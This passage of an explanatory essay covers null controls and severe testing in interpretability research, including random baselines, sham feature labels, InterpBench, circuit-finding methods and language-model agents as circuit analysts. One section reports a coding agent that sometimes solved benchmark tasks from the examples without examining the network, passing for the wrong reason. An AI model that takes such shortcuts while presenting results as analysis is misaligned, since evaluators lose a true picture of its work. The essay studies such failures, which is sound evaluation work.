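| Each point's number of links, roughly, with some links lost | 20 | 20 | 51 |

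The third comparison missed nearly all the hubs because a hub is a point with many links, and its random networks had points with just as many. It can detect only links that are more concentrated than in those random networks. The fourth comparison was faulty because the program that generated its random networks deleted links from a point to itself and merged duplicates. The random networks therefore often had fewer links than the original, and everything seemed to have a centre by comparison. The real networks could not have revealed this, since the fourth comparison gave almost the same count on them as the first. The fault showed up on the 20 networks without hubs, which is a good reason to test any new null model on known negatives before using it.

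A comparison is also faulty if it cannot vary. In Mahale's study, 73.2 per cent of pairs of GPT-2 circuits led to different statements, compared with 67.7 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes, so the circuit search appeared less consistent than chance.

This was an artefact of the larger random circuits. A random circuit with 1,000 or more of GPT-2's 32,491 connections touches all 156 of its attention heads and MLPs, so random circuits of that size always lead to the same statement and agree perfectly. Comparing only circuits of equal size reversed the result, but that average still includes sizes at which the random circuits could not disagree. Small circuits allow a fairer comparison. At ten connections, 45 per cent of the real pairs disagreed, compared with 73 per cent of the random pairs.

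### Two comparisons for one direction

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that a finding can depend heavily on which of two sensible comparisons a researcher uses. The experiment gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This sentence made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models hardly ever mentioned the expert when they explained their choice. They might still have been using the expert's opinion internally while explaining, so Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in their activity that encoded which answer the expert had named.

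In one model, the direction predicted the named answer, explaining 95 per cent of the variation, and editing the activity along it had the largest effect in the study. Eftekharizadeh first compared it with a random direction that matched how the model's activity normally varies. The fitted direction had a clearly larger effect in all three runs. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the records of which answer the expert had named and fitted a new direction in the same way. This new direction could not represent the expert's choice, yet edits of similar size along it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect.

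Most of the effect therefore came from something other than which answer the expert gave, and the first comparison would not have shown this. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment hasn't established that the model uses the expert's opinion when it explains itself. The model could still use it through a route that these edits didn't touch.

### Is a random network really empty?

Random networks are a less clear-cut control than a dead fish, because they still process their input. If a trained network scores no higher than a random one, the finding may still be true of both. For example, *The Dead Salmons* warns against concluding from such a result that BERT's early and late layers lack information about nouns and verbs, since much of that information is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

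Brain researchers had a similar argument about *Cluster failure*. A critic, Slotnick, objected that resting scans are not a proper null because resting brains are active in organised ways, and that some of the "false" clusters were real resting activity. In *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) agreed that the scans have a lot of structure. But they argued that the programs were supposed to detect responses to a task, and the same background activity is present during a task, so a sound method has to cope with it. They had also found the same error rates without resting scans, by randomly splitting a group of similar people who had all done the same task, so that there was no true difference between the halves regardless of what activity the scans contained.

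Slotnick's objection had some merit. Eklund and colleagues later found that breathing, heartbeat and similar disturbances had probably caused some of the excess errors in single-group permutation tests, especially in scans from Oulu, Finland. Cleaning the scans and testing for both increases and decreases brought the error rate of these tests to about 5 per cent. But cleaning did not fix the standard cluster method they checked, so structure in the resting scans cannot fully explain that method's failure.

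The same reasoning applies to neural networks. If researchers claim only that a layer's activity contains information about nouns and verbs, finding the same information in a random network doesn't count against them, and shuffled labels are the better comparison. If they claim that the network learned to work out parts of speech, they need to show an improvement over what the input supplies without any learning. Suppose guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, a probe on random networks gives 70, and a probe on the trained network gives 75. The trained network clearly contains the information, but only 5 of the 25 points above guessing depend on training.

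Those 5 points also do not measure how much the trained network does. It might have discarded the original traces of the words and worked out the property afresh, and the probe could still score 70. Or it might rely heavily on information that a random network would only pass along. The scores cannot distinguish these cases. To find out what the trained network does with the information, researchers have to change its activity and see what happens.

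## What must a true explanation predict?

Researchers may explain a finding wrongly even when chance cannot account for it. For years, study after study found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy than among women who did not, and many doctors concluded that the hormones protected the heart. But when researchers assigned women at random to hormones or a placebo, the hormones increased the risk of heart disease. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) explains in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that the women who took hormones in the earlier studies were also healthier, better educated and less obese than the others.

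The randomised trial was a consequence test, which checks a prediction that wasn't used to find or select the explanation. If the hormones prevented heart disease, women randomly assigned to take them should have had less of it. If healthier women had just been more likely to take hormones, random assignment should have removed the apparent benefit. A larger observational study would have made chance an even less likely explanation, but it would not have distinguished between these two explanations.

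### Severe tests

Mayo argues that a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. She calls such a test severe. To illustrate a test that isn't severe, she describes a Texan who fires at random at the side of a barn and then paints targets around the clusters of bullet holes. The holes would be in the middle of the targets however badly he aimed, so they aren't evidence that he is a good shot.

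She also gives an example of a severe test. Three scales agree on her weight before a trip, and after it they all show a gain of at least four pounds. To check the scales, she picks up three one-pound books, and each scale correctly shows three pounds more. Faulty scales would probably have disagreed with one another or misweighed the books, so she has good evidence that she gained weight.

A test can be severe for one claim and not for another. In *Response to Ben Recht's post* (2024), Mayo writes that a statistically significant result severely tests only the claim that the null hypothesis is false. It doesn't severely test an explanation of the effect, even one that would account for it. For example, comparing a probe's score with its scores on random networks can severely test the claim that training made a difference, but not the claim that the network uses the information the probe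 detects.

### The base-rate objection

The main criticism of this account is that a claim can pass a severe test and still be very unlikely. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong for 5 per cent of sick people and 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, 95 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy. A randomly chosen person who tests positive therefore has the disease with a probability of only

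95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

The claim that this person is sick has passed a test it would have failed 95 per cent of the time if it were false. The philosopher Colin Howson concluded that passing such a test is not a good reason to believe a claim.

Mayo replies that if a person is picked at random from a population with a known rate of disease, statisticians should use that rate. Significance tests, Mayo says, are for claims that have no such rate, including most scientific hypotheses. Dethier agrees and points out that the founders of these tests said the same.

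Another critic, Peter Achinstein, argued that people still want to know how probable a claim is, not how well it has done in tests. Mayo's *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997) answers with the example of a student from a group in which only one in 1,000 is ready for college. The student passes an admissions test that 95 per cent of unready students fail. In a calculation that starts from the group's rate, the student is still probably not ready. The same would be true whatever the test result, so the student had no chance to show otherwise. *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014) adds that a group's rate is not automatically the probability for a particular member. Dethier thinks the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share Mayo's view.

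The objection does matter for tools that produce thousands of candidate explanations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 feature labels are correct, and a test accepts 95 per cent of the correct labels and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It accepts 95 correct labels and 495 wrong ones. Mayo would also distrust these results, because someone who tests 10,000 labels is almost certain to find some that pass. On either view, explanations from a large search need a stricter test.

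### A description that contains nothing

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often common tests accept explanations that are empty or wrong. Its simplest case comes from physics, where researchers often replace a complicated system with a few variables. For example, they can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the position of every molecule. In a good reduced description, these variables alone should be enough to predict their future values, a property called closure.

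Now consider a description that represents every state of the system by the number zero:

Q(x) = 0

The description predicts that the next value will be zero, and it is always right. The study tested it on 129 published chaotic systems, whose behaviour is very hard to predict far ahead. It passed the closure test on 124 of them. The other five failed only because the program had to evaluate the original equations at a point where they are undefined. A version without that step passed on all 129.

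The study then added a consequence test. A reduced description also had to preserve some observables, which are measurable quantities that the researchers chose in advance. For a single observable, the score is

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

and a description needs more than 0.5 to pass. If the true values are 2, 4 and 6, a description that recovers 3, 4 and 5 scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The zero description recovers 0 each time and gets 1 − 56/8 = −6, which the study records as −1, its lowest possible score. The zero description failed this test on all 129 systems.

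A test that rejected everything would have done just as well, so the study also included 24 systems with a slow part and a fast part, in which the correct reduction keeps the slow part. Closure alone accepted 47 of 72 bad reductions. Some of these kept only the fast part, which soon dies away and is then easy to predict. The two tests together accepted all 24 correct reductions and none of the 72 bad ones.

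When a program had to find the reductions itself, only 17 of the 24 it found passed, and it found none that passed for the chaotic systems. The study therefore hasn't shown that the combined test can recognise a good description of those systems. The test also depends on the choice of observables, because a description could preserve the chosen ones and lose everything else of interest.

### Three acceptance rates

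The study evaluates tests with three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of known empty or wrong candidates that the test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known correct candidates that it accepts.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the known nulls, that also pass a separate consequence test.

Suppose a test of feature labels accepts 2 of 20 sham labels (10 per cent) and 9 of 10 labels known to be correct (90 per cent). It then accepts 100 new labels, and 60 of these pass an ablation test. Researchers can measure the first two rates only on labels they already know to be right or wrong. They can measure the ablation pass rate on new labels, but a low rate may mean either that the labels are wrong or that the ablation test misses real effects.

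### Matching one network to another

Linear CKA, a popular score for comparing how two networks represent things, measures whether texts that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. It can't test a proposed mapping from one network's activity to the other's, because the mapping isn't part of the calculation.

The study fitted such mappings between Pythia language models of different sizes and then rotated them at random, which destroyed the match. The reconstruction score, which measures how accurately the mapping reproduces the second model's activity, typically fell from 0.82 to −0.96 (1 is perfect), while CKA stayed at 0.61. A rule that accepted a mapping if either score exceeded 0.5 accepted 12 of 20 wrong mappings, and 12 of 15 in a similar experiment on models of proteins. CKA caused most of these errors, since the reconstruction score alone would have accepted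 two of the 20 and none of the 15.

For the consequence test, the researchers changed the first model's activity at one token, used the mapping to translate the change, and applied it to the second model. If the mapping is right, the two models' outputs should shift in similar ways. The typical correlation between the shifts was 0.80 for the real mappings and about zero for the rotated ones. The test accepted the real mapping for every pair of models and rejected all the wrong ones.

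An earlier version of the test failed because it replaced the activity at every token with a single average, which pushed both models towards the same common words. A control that used random tokens scored 0.70, while the real mapping scored 0.39. Consequence tests therefore need negative controls too. Even a careful intervention can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as in the patching experiments on GPT-2.

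### Do feature labels survive ablation?

The study also trained four sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models. It labelled each feature with the next token that became most likely, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active. A label passed if the token was more than four times as frequent as usual. The test rejected all 16 nulls, which included random directions and almost inactive features. But the nulls were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2.

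The researchers then took the 150 features with the highest scores from each autoencoder and removed them one at a time while the model read new text. If a feature labelled "Tuesday" helps the model to predict that word, removing it should damage predictions of "Tuesday" more than other predictions. They calculated

S = (extra error on the labelled token − extra error elsewhere) / standard error

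and counted a label as supported if S was above 1.96 and the error on the labelled token had increased. Of the 405 features they could test fully, 45 per cent had support. For comparison, they removed other features that were about equally active but had different labels, and measured the effect on the same token. Only 0.5 per cent of these controls passed, so the labels clearly contain information about what the features do.

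The other 55 per cent of labels may still be right, because the ablation test can miss real effects. To measure how often it does, the researchers used a positive control. For each labelled token, they calculated the direction in the model's activity that most directly raises that token's score, then removed it, which should damage predictions of the token. In the smaller model (160 million weights), the test detected the damage in 90 per cent of cases. In the larger model (410 million), it detected the damage in 55 per cent of cases in one layer and 7 per cent in the other. In that second layer, removing the direction usually damaged predictions of the token less than it damaged other predictions. A feature that fails the test in the larger model may therefore still do what its label suggests.

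In the smaller model, 40 per cent of the features had support. If the test detects 90 per cent of real effects, the true share would be about 0.40/0.90, or 44 per cent. But the control directions act on the token as directly as possible, and a feature's effect may be weaker and therefore easier to miss. The 90 per cent figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the control only for layers where it rarely had the wrong effect.

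More labels, 65 per cent, had support when the researchers switched features on where they were normally inactive. These included 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. One possible reason is that two features promote the same word, so removing one changes little, but adding either still makes the word more likely. Altogether, 70 per cent of the labels passed at least one of the two tests. The second test had no matched controls, though, so nobody knows how many wrong labels would pass it.

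The 45 per cent figure also excludes 191 features whose tokens were too rare in the new text for the features to be tested. Of these, 118 had the same label, "send", because one article used for labelling repeatedly mentioned the name Townsend. If all 191 count as unsupported, the figure falls to 31 per cent.

### Cases where explanations disagree

A consequence test is most useful when rival explanations predict different results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend stating what operation a part performs, then working out what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. In their example, mice had to wait before making a movement, and activity in both halves of the brain during the wait predicted the movement. Each half might have held the plan by itself, both might have held copies, or each might have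 needed the other.

Recording more of the same activity would not have settled the question, so Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half. Its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

The same approach works for a model that may be using a shortcut. For example, a language model might read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first. It does very well on a standard test, but a researcher suspects that it simply answers "yes" when all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. This shortcut usually gives the right answer on the standard test, so the researcher needs pairs of sentences for which the shortcut and real understanding give different answers, like the last two pairs in the table.

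| First sentence | Second sentence | Answer from meaning | Answer from shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tall doctor paid the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." | Yes | Yes |
| "The tall doctor paid the actor." | "The lawyer slept." | No | No |
| "The doctor paid the actor." | "The actor paid the doctor." | No | Yes |
| "The doctor paid the actor." | "A performer received money." | Yes | No |

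The researcher writes 100 new pairs with swapped roles, like the third row, and 100 with new wording, like the fourth. Before running the model, they predict that a model using the shortcut will answer "yes" to at least 90 of the swapped pairs and at most 10 of the reworded ones. A model that uses the meaning should do the opposite. If the model answers "yes" to 95 swapped pairs and 4 reworded ones, the shortcut explanation has passed a test it would almost certainly have failed if the model had used the meaning.

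But if the model answers "yes" to 95 swapped pairs and 91 reworded ones, both explanations have failed. Perhaps the model matches related words, such as "actor" and "performer", but ignores who did what to whom. This fits all the results, but the researcher thought of it after seeing them, so it needs its own test. The researcher could use "The performer gave the physician money" as the second sentence, since the new explanation predicts "yes" and the other two predict "no".

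These tests cover only the model's answers. If the researcher also claims that a particular attention head compares the words, ablating that head should change the answers to the swapped pairs but leave unrelated abilities mostly intact.

### Fixing the prediction in advance

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, give a famous example of a successful prediction. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar in a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later, so Darwin could not have adjusted his explanation to fit it. Biderman and colleagues warn, however, that correct predictions are not enough for understanding, since people can often predict a result by extending a curve through earlier ones.

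Fixing a prediction in advance helps only if researchers keep to it. Rubin (2025) argues that departures from a registered plan increase the risk of false positives, and so reduce the severity of the test, by an unknown amount. In the study of null controls, the researchers fixed their plan for the ablation test on 1 September 2026. The first run supported 46 per cent of the labels and 7 per cent of the controls. They then changed several parts of the analysis, including how they chose labels and how they removed features. The researchers list the changes, and many were improvements. The main result barely changed, but the final figures come from a procedure that they designed after seeing the first ones.

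Researchers can also rescue a failed explanation by weakening it until it cannot fail. The study calls this a "vacuous repair" and compares it to the description that maps everything to zero. For example, "this feature represents Tuesday" could become "this feature is involved in predicting some words", which would be consistent with nearly any experimental result but gives almost no information about the feature.

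### Repair as a consequence test

Lazebnik judges an explanation of a radio by whether it lets someone repair the radio. This is a demanding test when the radio is badly tuned, but not when it has a burnt part, which anyone can replace. Mapping Ignorance's *Biologists can't understand biology* compares replacing such a part to the drug industry's search for a single "target" that causes a disease.

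A random setting of the badly tuned radio has only one chance in 100,000 of being right. If an engineer calculates the setting from an explanation of the circuit and the radio plays at the first attempt, the explanation has passed a severe test. Trying every combination will also get the radio to play eventually, but that doesn't test the explanation, because it would work even with a wrong explanation or none.

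Even a repair that works at the first attempt can mislead if a change in one place compensates for a fault in another, as it did in the artificial organisms that the language models cured. A stricter test therefore requires the explanation to predict something besides the success of the repair. If the fault is in the radio's tuning circuit, a suitable signal fed in after that circuit should produce sound even before the repair. If it doesn't, there must be a fault further along.

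Jonas and Kording describe a related standard for understanding a brain region. Researchers would need to know its inputs, its outputs and how it transforms one into the other so accurately that they could replace the region with an artificial part. In a neural network, they could similarly replace some units with a short program written from the explanation. If the network still worked normally on new and unusual inputs, that would be strong evidence that the explanation is right about what the units do. It would be weaker evidence about how they do it, because either of the two XOR circuits could replace the other without changing any output.

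## Does success on a known system show that a tool works on an unknown one?

Researchers can also start with a program and build a network that runs it, rather than write a program to replace part of an existing network. They then know the right explanation before they test a tool. If the tool fails, its users need a good reason to trust it on anything harder. They learn less if it succeeds, because the tool may have relied on something that only the artificial system has.

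### Networks built from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a network with attention heads and MLPs. The compiler lists the program's operations and the values each can produce. It turns operations on single tokens into MLPs and operations that combine tokens into attention heads, arranges them in order in layers, and writes out the weights. One program calculates, at every token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head in the next layer averages the marks so far, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An explanation of this network is wrong if it leaves out the MLP or the attention head, or gives either one a different job.

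Most of a compiled network's weights and activity are zero, and each variable has its own place in the residual stream, so a tool might find the right parts only because little else is active. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits, most of which were compiled from programs. They decided in advance which parts of each new network should match which parts of the circuit. Training then rewarded the network for giving the right outputs, for changing its output exactly as the original circuit would when a matched part was patched, and for keeping its output unchanged when any other part was patched.

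The last requirement is necessary because other parts can interfere without causing errors. Suppose a network should calculate 3x + 2. Unit 1 holds 3x + 2, units 2 and 3 both hold x, and the output is unit 1 plus unit 2 minus unit 3. The output is right for every x, and patching unit 1 always has the expected effect. But patching unit 2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 instead of 5, so unit 1 is not the whole mechanism.

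The finished networks have weights much like those of ordinary trained networks. Their known circuits are slightly less certain than Tracr's, because a part outside the circuit can still add a constant amount to the output. Replacing such parts with zeros changed the output. Gupta and colleagues concede this may mean that the circuits "are not entirely true", though they also consider zeros an unreliable replacement. These constants might explain why a score based on replacing parts with zeros ranked an altered circuit above the true one so often in Geng and colleagues' tests.

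### Missed and invented connections

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) compared three circuit-finding methods on the 16 main InterpBench networks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output. EAP-ig averages gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does for heat maps. The team's own method, CircuitLasso, predicts each part's activity from that of earlier parts, with a penalty that keeps the number of connections small. It uses no interventions and no gradients of the network.

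The 16 circuits have 53 connections in total. The table adds up the results for all of them, averaged over three runs and rounded.

| Method | True connections found | True connections missed | Connections invented | Share of errors that were misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 17 | 36 | 14 | 72% |
| EAP-ig | 27 | 26 | 9 | 75% |
| CircuitLasso | 23 | 30 | 7 | 81% |

All three methods mostly erred by missing connections, so a connection's absence from one of these circuits is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The connections they did report were also unreliable. Of the 31 that EAP reported, 14 were false, as were about a quarter of those reported by each of the other two methods. In one network with three true connections, every method missed all three and reported two false ones.

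The balance between missed and invented connections depends partly on how many connections a method reports. A stricter threshold usually leads to more misses and fewer inventions, and CircuitLasso's penalty tends to have the same effect. Yin and colleagues consider invented connections the worse problem in practice. Which error is worse depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know all the connections that can produce it.

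### Language models as analysts

Someone still has to work out what the parts of a circuit do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components, each labelled with a short description and one of five tags, such as "indicator" for an MLP that marks each "x" and "aggregator" for a head that averages the marks.

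The language model receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines the activity, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs code to test the hypothesis by intervening. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the model can try again, with a limit of three attempts. Finally, it describes the whole circuit's task. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four models being tested, also scored all the descriptions. Because a model may favour its own work, only the lower of the two scores counted. The lower scores agreed well with human judgments on a sample.

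The researchers also tried three of the models on a naturally trained network, Llama-3-8B, using a published ten-component circuit for adding three numbers.

| Model | Correct tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Correct on Llama (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 |
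| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The tags make the models look better than they were. Of the 163 components, 72 have the tag "mapper", so a model that always gave that answer would get 44 per cent right. Qwen3-Coder got two thirds of the tags right but usually could not say what the components did.

Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark but was completely wrong about seven of the ten Llama components. It often assumed that a component helped cause the right answer when the component's activity only pointed to that answer and removing it hardly changed the output. The benchmark could not have revealed this weakness, because every component in it has a real function. Ten components are too few to rank the models, and the correct roles in Llama are less certain than those in the benchmark because Khan and colleagues had to work them out from their own interventions.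 Even so, GPT-5.4 got one description out of ten wrong and Gemini got seven wrong, which is a large difference between models that had labeled similar shares of the tags correctly.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let it choose its own method. It described the task correctly about 77 per cent of the time, as often as the same model did with the prescribed steps. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

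Simulated data can also reveal the answer in less obvious ways. Researchers often use simulations to test methods for inferring from observations which variables cause which. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, then calculates each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. The method receives only the resulting numbers and must recover the diagram. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that effects in such data usually vary more than their causes, so the variances alone largely reveal the causal order.

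Suppose A causes B and B causes C:

A = noise, B = A + noise, C = B + noise

If each noise term has a variance of 1, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable adds its own variation to that of the one before it. Sorting the variables by variance gives the correct causal order. Ordinary regression then shows that C depends on B and not directly on A.

If the noise follows a bell curve, a chain in the opposite direction can produce exactly the same data. C would have a variance of 3, B would be two thirds of C plus noise with a variance of 2/3, and A would be half of B plus noise with a variance of 1/2. No method can distinguish the two chains from observations alone without some information about the noise. Sorting by variance succeeds only because simulators rarely produce the second kind of chain. They typically draw weights between 0.5 and 2, positive or negative.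 Two thirds of these are larger than 1 in size, which makes an effect vary more than its cause.

Some well-known methods exploit this, although nobody designed them to. NOTEARS, for example, looks for the diagram with the smallest total squared error. If it draws an arrow from A to B, the error is 1 for A, which it can't predict, plus 1 for B, making 2. An arrow from B to A leaves an error of 2 for B and 0.5 for A, making 2.5, so NOTEARS chooses the correct arrow. Suppose all three variables are lengths in metres and somebody records A in centimetres instead. The variance of A becomes 10,000. The correct arrow then leaves an error of 10,001 and the wrong one 5,002, so NOTEARS reverses the arrow although only A's unit has changed.

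In Reisach and colleagues' simulations, variance rose along more than 94 per cent of the paths from cause to effect, on average. A crude program that only sorted the variables by variance and then ran regressions did about as well as NOTEARS and another leading method, GOLEM. When the researchers standardised the data, giving every variable a variance of 1, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM performed far worse. In a real data set on signalling proteins, variance rose along only 57 per cent of the paths, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. There is no general reason to expect variance to rise from cause to effect. For example, how far a darts player stands from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the landing distance may well vary less than the standing distance.

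Standardising doesn't remove every clue. In the chain above, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, between A and B, and 2/√6, or about 0.82, between B and C. Correlations tend to rise in the causal direction in simulations of this kind, and Reisach and colleagues used this to guess the direction of a standardised chain correctly more often than chance.

Yin and colleagues point out that their circuit method can't exploit variances in this way, even though it uses a similar regression, because the order of the network's layers already determines the direction of every arrow. But InterpBench might have a leak of its own. Gupta and colleagues write that their training makes the parts outside the circuit constant on ordinary inputs. To the extent that this is true, a program could find much of the circuit by listing the parts whose activity varies, which would not work in an ordinary language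 model. Such a program would be a useful baseline.

### Real devices with known wiring

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) measure real physical systems instead of using simulated data. They built a wind tunnel, in which two fans push air past pressure sensors, and a light tunnel, in which coloured light passes through two rotating polarising filters. A computer controls the fans, lights and filters, and can record millions of measurements a day. Physical laws and randomised experiments show which variables affect which.

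Under Malus's law, the light passing through two polarizing filters is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them. In one test, a program that searches for formulas found this law in every run on simulated measurements with Gaussian noise. On real measurements, the formulas from five runs varied greatly with the program's random starting point, though all fit the data about equally well. A researcher who had tested the program only on simulated data would have overestimated its reliability on real data.

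Methods for finding causes also had mixed results. Two detected the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp's colour settings but did poorly on the effects of the filter angles and some weak extra lights. A third, PCMCI+, did about as well as random guessing on wind tunnel recordings, even though it was designed for that kind of data.

In each device's diagram, an arrow means that experiments or physics support an effect, but a missing arrow doesn't prove that there is none. Some connections that count as false may therefore be real but too weak for the experiments to detect.

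### When a tool fails

Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that a method meant to work in many settings should work on a simple optical experiment that matches the method's main assumptions.

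The argument is a good one about the burden of proof. A large language model contains everything that makes a small network hard to analyse, and much more, so anyone who trusts a tool that fails on the small network needs some other reason to trust it. But failure on an artificial system doesn't prove that the tool will fail on a natural one, because the tool may depend on something that natural systems have and the artificial one lacks. Sejnowski made a similar objection, that methods for brains need not work on chips.

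Gupta and colleagues found that EAP did badly on InterpBench, possibly because it relies on gradients and the benchmark's networks have very small ones. The gradients may be small because training continued until the networks followed their circuits perfectly. EAP might therefore do better on ordinary networks.

This reply is convincing only if it leads to a test. A defender who can't say which difference matters could use it to excuse any tool from any failure. Researchers could test the reply by training networks that follow the same circuits but have larger gradients. If EAP then found the circuits, they could reasonably attribute its earlier failure to the networks. Some existing evidence counts against this explanation. EAP-ig also relies on gradients and did much better on the same networks. CircuitLasso, which doesn't use gradients, made as many errors as EAP on the network where every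 method missed all three connections.

PCMCI+'s errors are harder to excuse, because the wind tunnel data suited the method. It is easier to excuse the two methods that missed the effects of the filter angles, since those effects break their assumptions. But many natural systems will break the same assumptions, which limits where researchers can use these two methods.

### When a tool succeeds

Success on a known system is weaker evidence, because the harder system may contain difficulties that the test left out. The formula-finding program succeeded on simulated light but failed on real light, and Gemini did well on small circuits but badly on Llama. TopK autoencoders recovered planted features far better than other designs, but on a real language model they scored little better than versions with random parts.

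Success on a known system still shows that a tool can work, and it gives an estimate of how often the tool detects an effect of a known size. It is stronger evidence if simple baselines fail the same test and if the known system resembles the unknown one in ways that affect the tool. To check this kind of resemblance, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, a method that patches connections to decide which to keep, on compiled, InterpBench and ordinarily trained networks that performed the same tasks. They then replaced the activity of the parts ACDC had rejected with averages and measured how accurate each network remained. The InterpBench results followed those of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' results did. This supports applying conclusions from InterpBench to small ordinary networks, but gives little reason to extend them to large language models.

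Gamella and colleagues also say that they could establish the correct answers for their devices only because the devices are small and simple, and that a method that succeeds on them may therefore not succeed on larger and more complex systems.

### Better test systems

Each InterpBench network performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many with the same parts. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on their networks because there were too few features to find. The networks also have no backup components outside the circuit, since training penalised any other part that affected the output. A tool that relies on ablation could do well on them and then fail on a language model whose later layers compensate for the ablated part. To test for this, researchers could build a network with two circuits, each enough to produce the behaviour, and check whether a tool finds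 both.

The noise should also be realistic. Real sensors drift, and a change in the weather affects every pressure sensor in the wind tunnel at once. A simulation that adds independent bell-curve noise to each measurement leaves out these shared disturbances.

Analysts, including language models, should not already know the answers. Khan and colleagues left out the well-known circuit for completing sentences with the right name because a model could repeat the published account. Analysts also need to fix a tool's settings before they see any answers. In the heat map tests, researchers instead chose the settings that scored best on the questions used in the test.

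Even a hidden answer may be too easy to find. Researchers often train a language model on one narrow topic and then test whether a tool can discover the topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models before and after this training. The difference clearly revealed the topic, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many topics and would probably leave much weaker traces, so the paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated material as possible without preventing the model from learning the planted behaviour.

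Finally, a set of test systems should include some with nothing to find. The 16 networks in Yin and colleagues' comparison each have between two and eight true connections, so they can't test whether a method correctly returns an empty circuit. Researchers could add random networks, and could also give analysts parts that look relevant but make almost no difference to the output, like the ones in Llama that misled Gemini.
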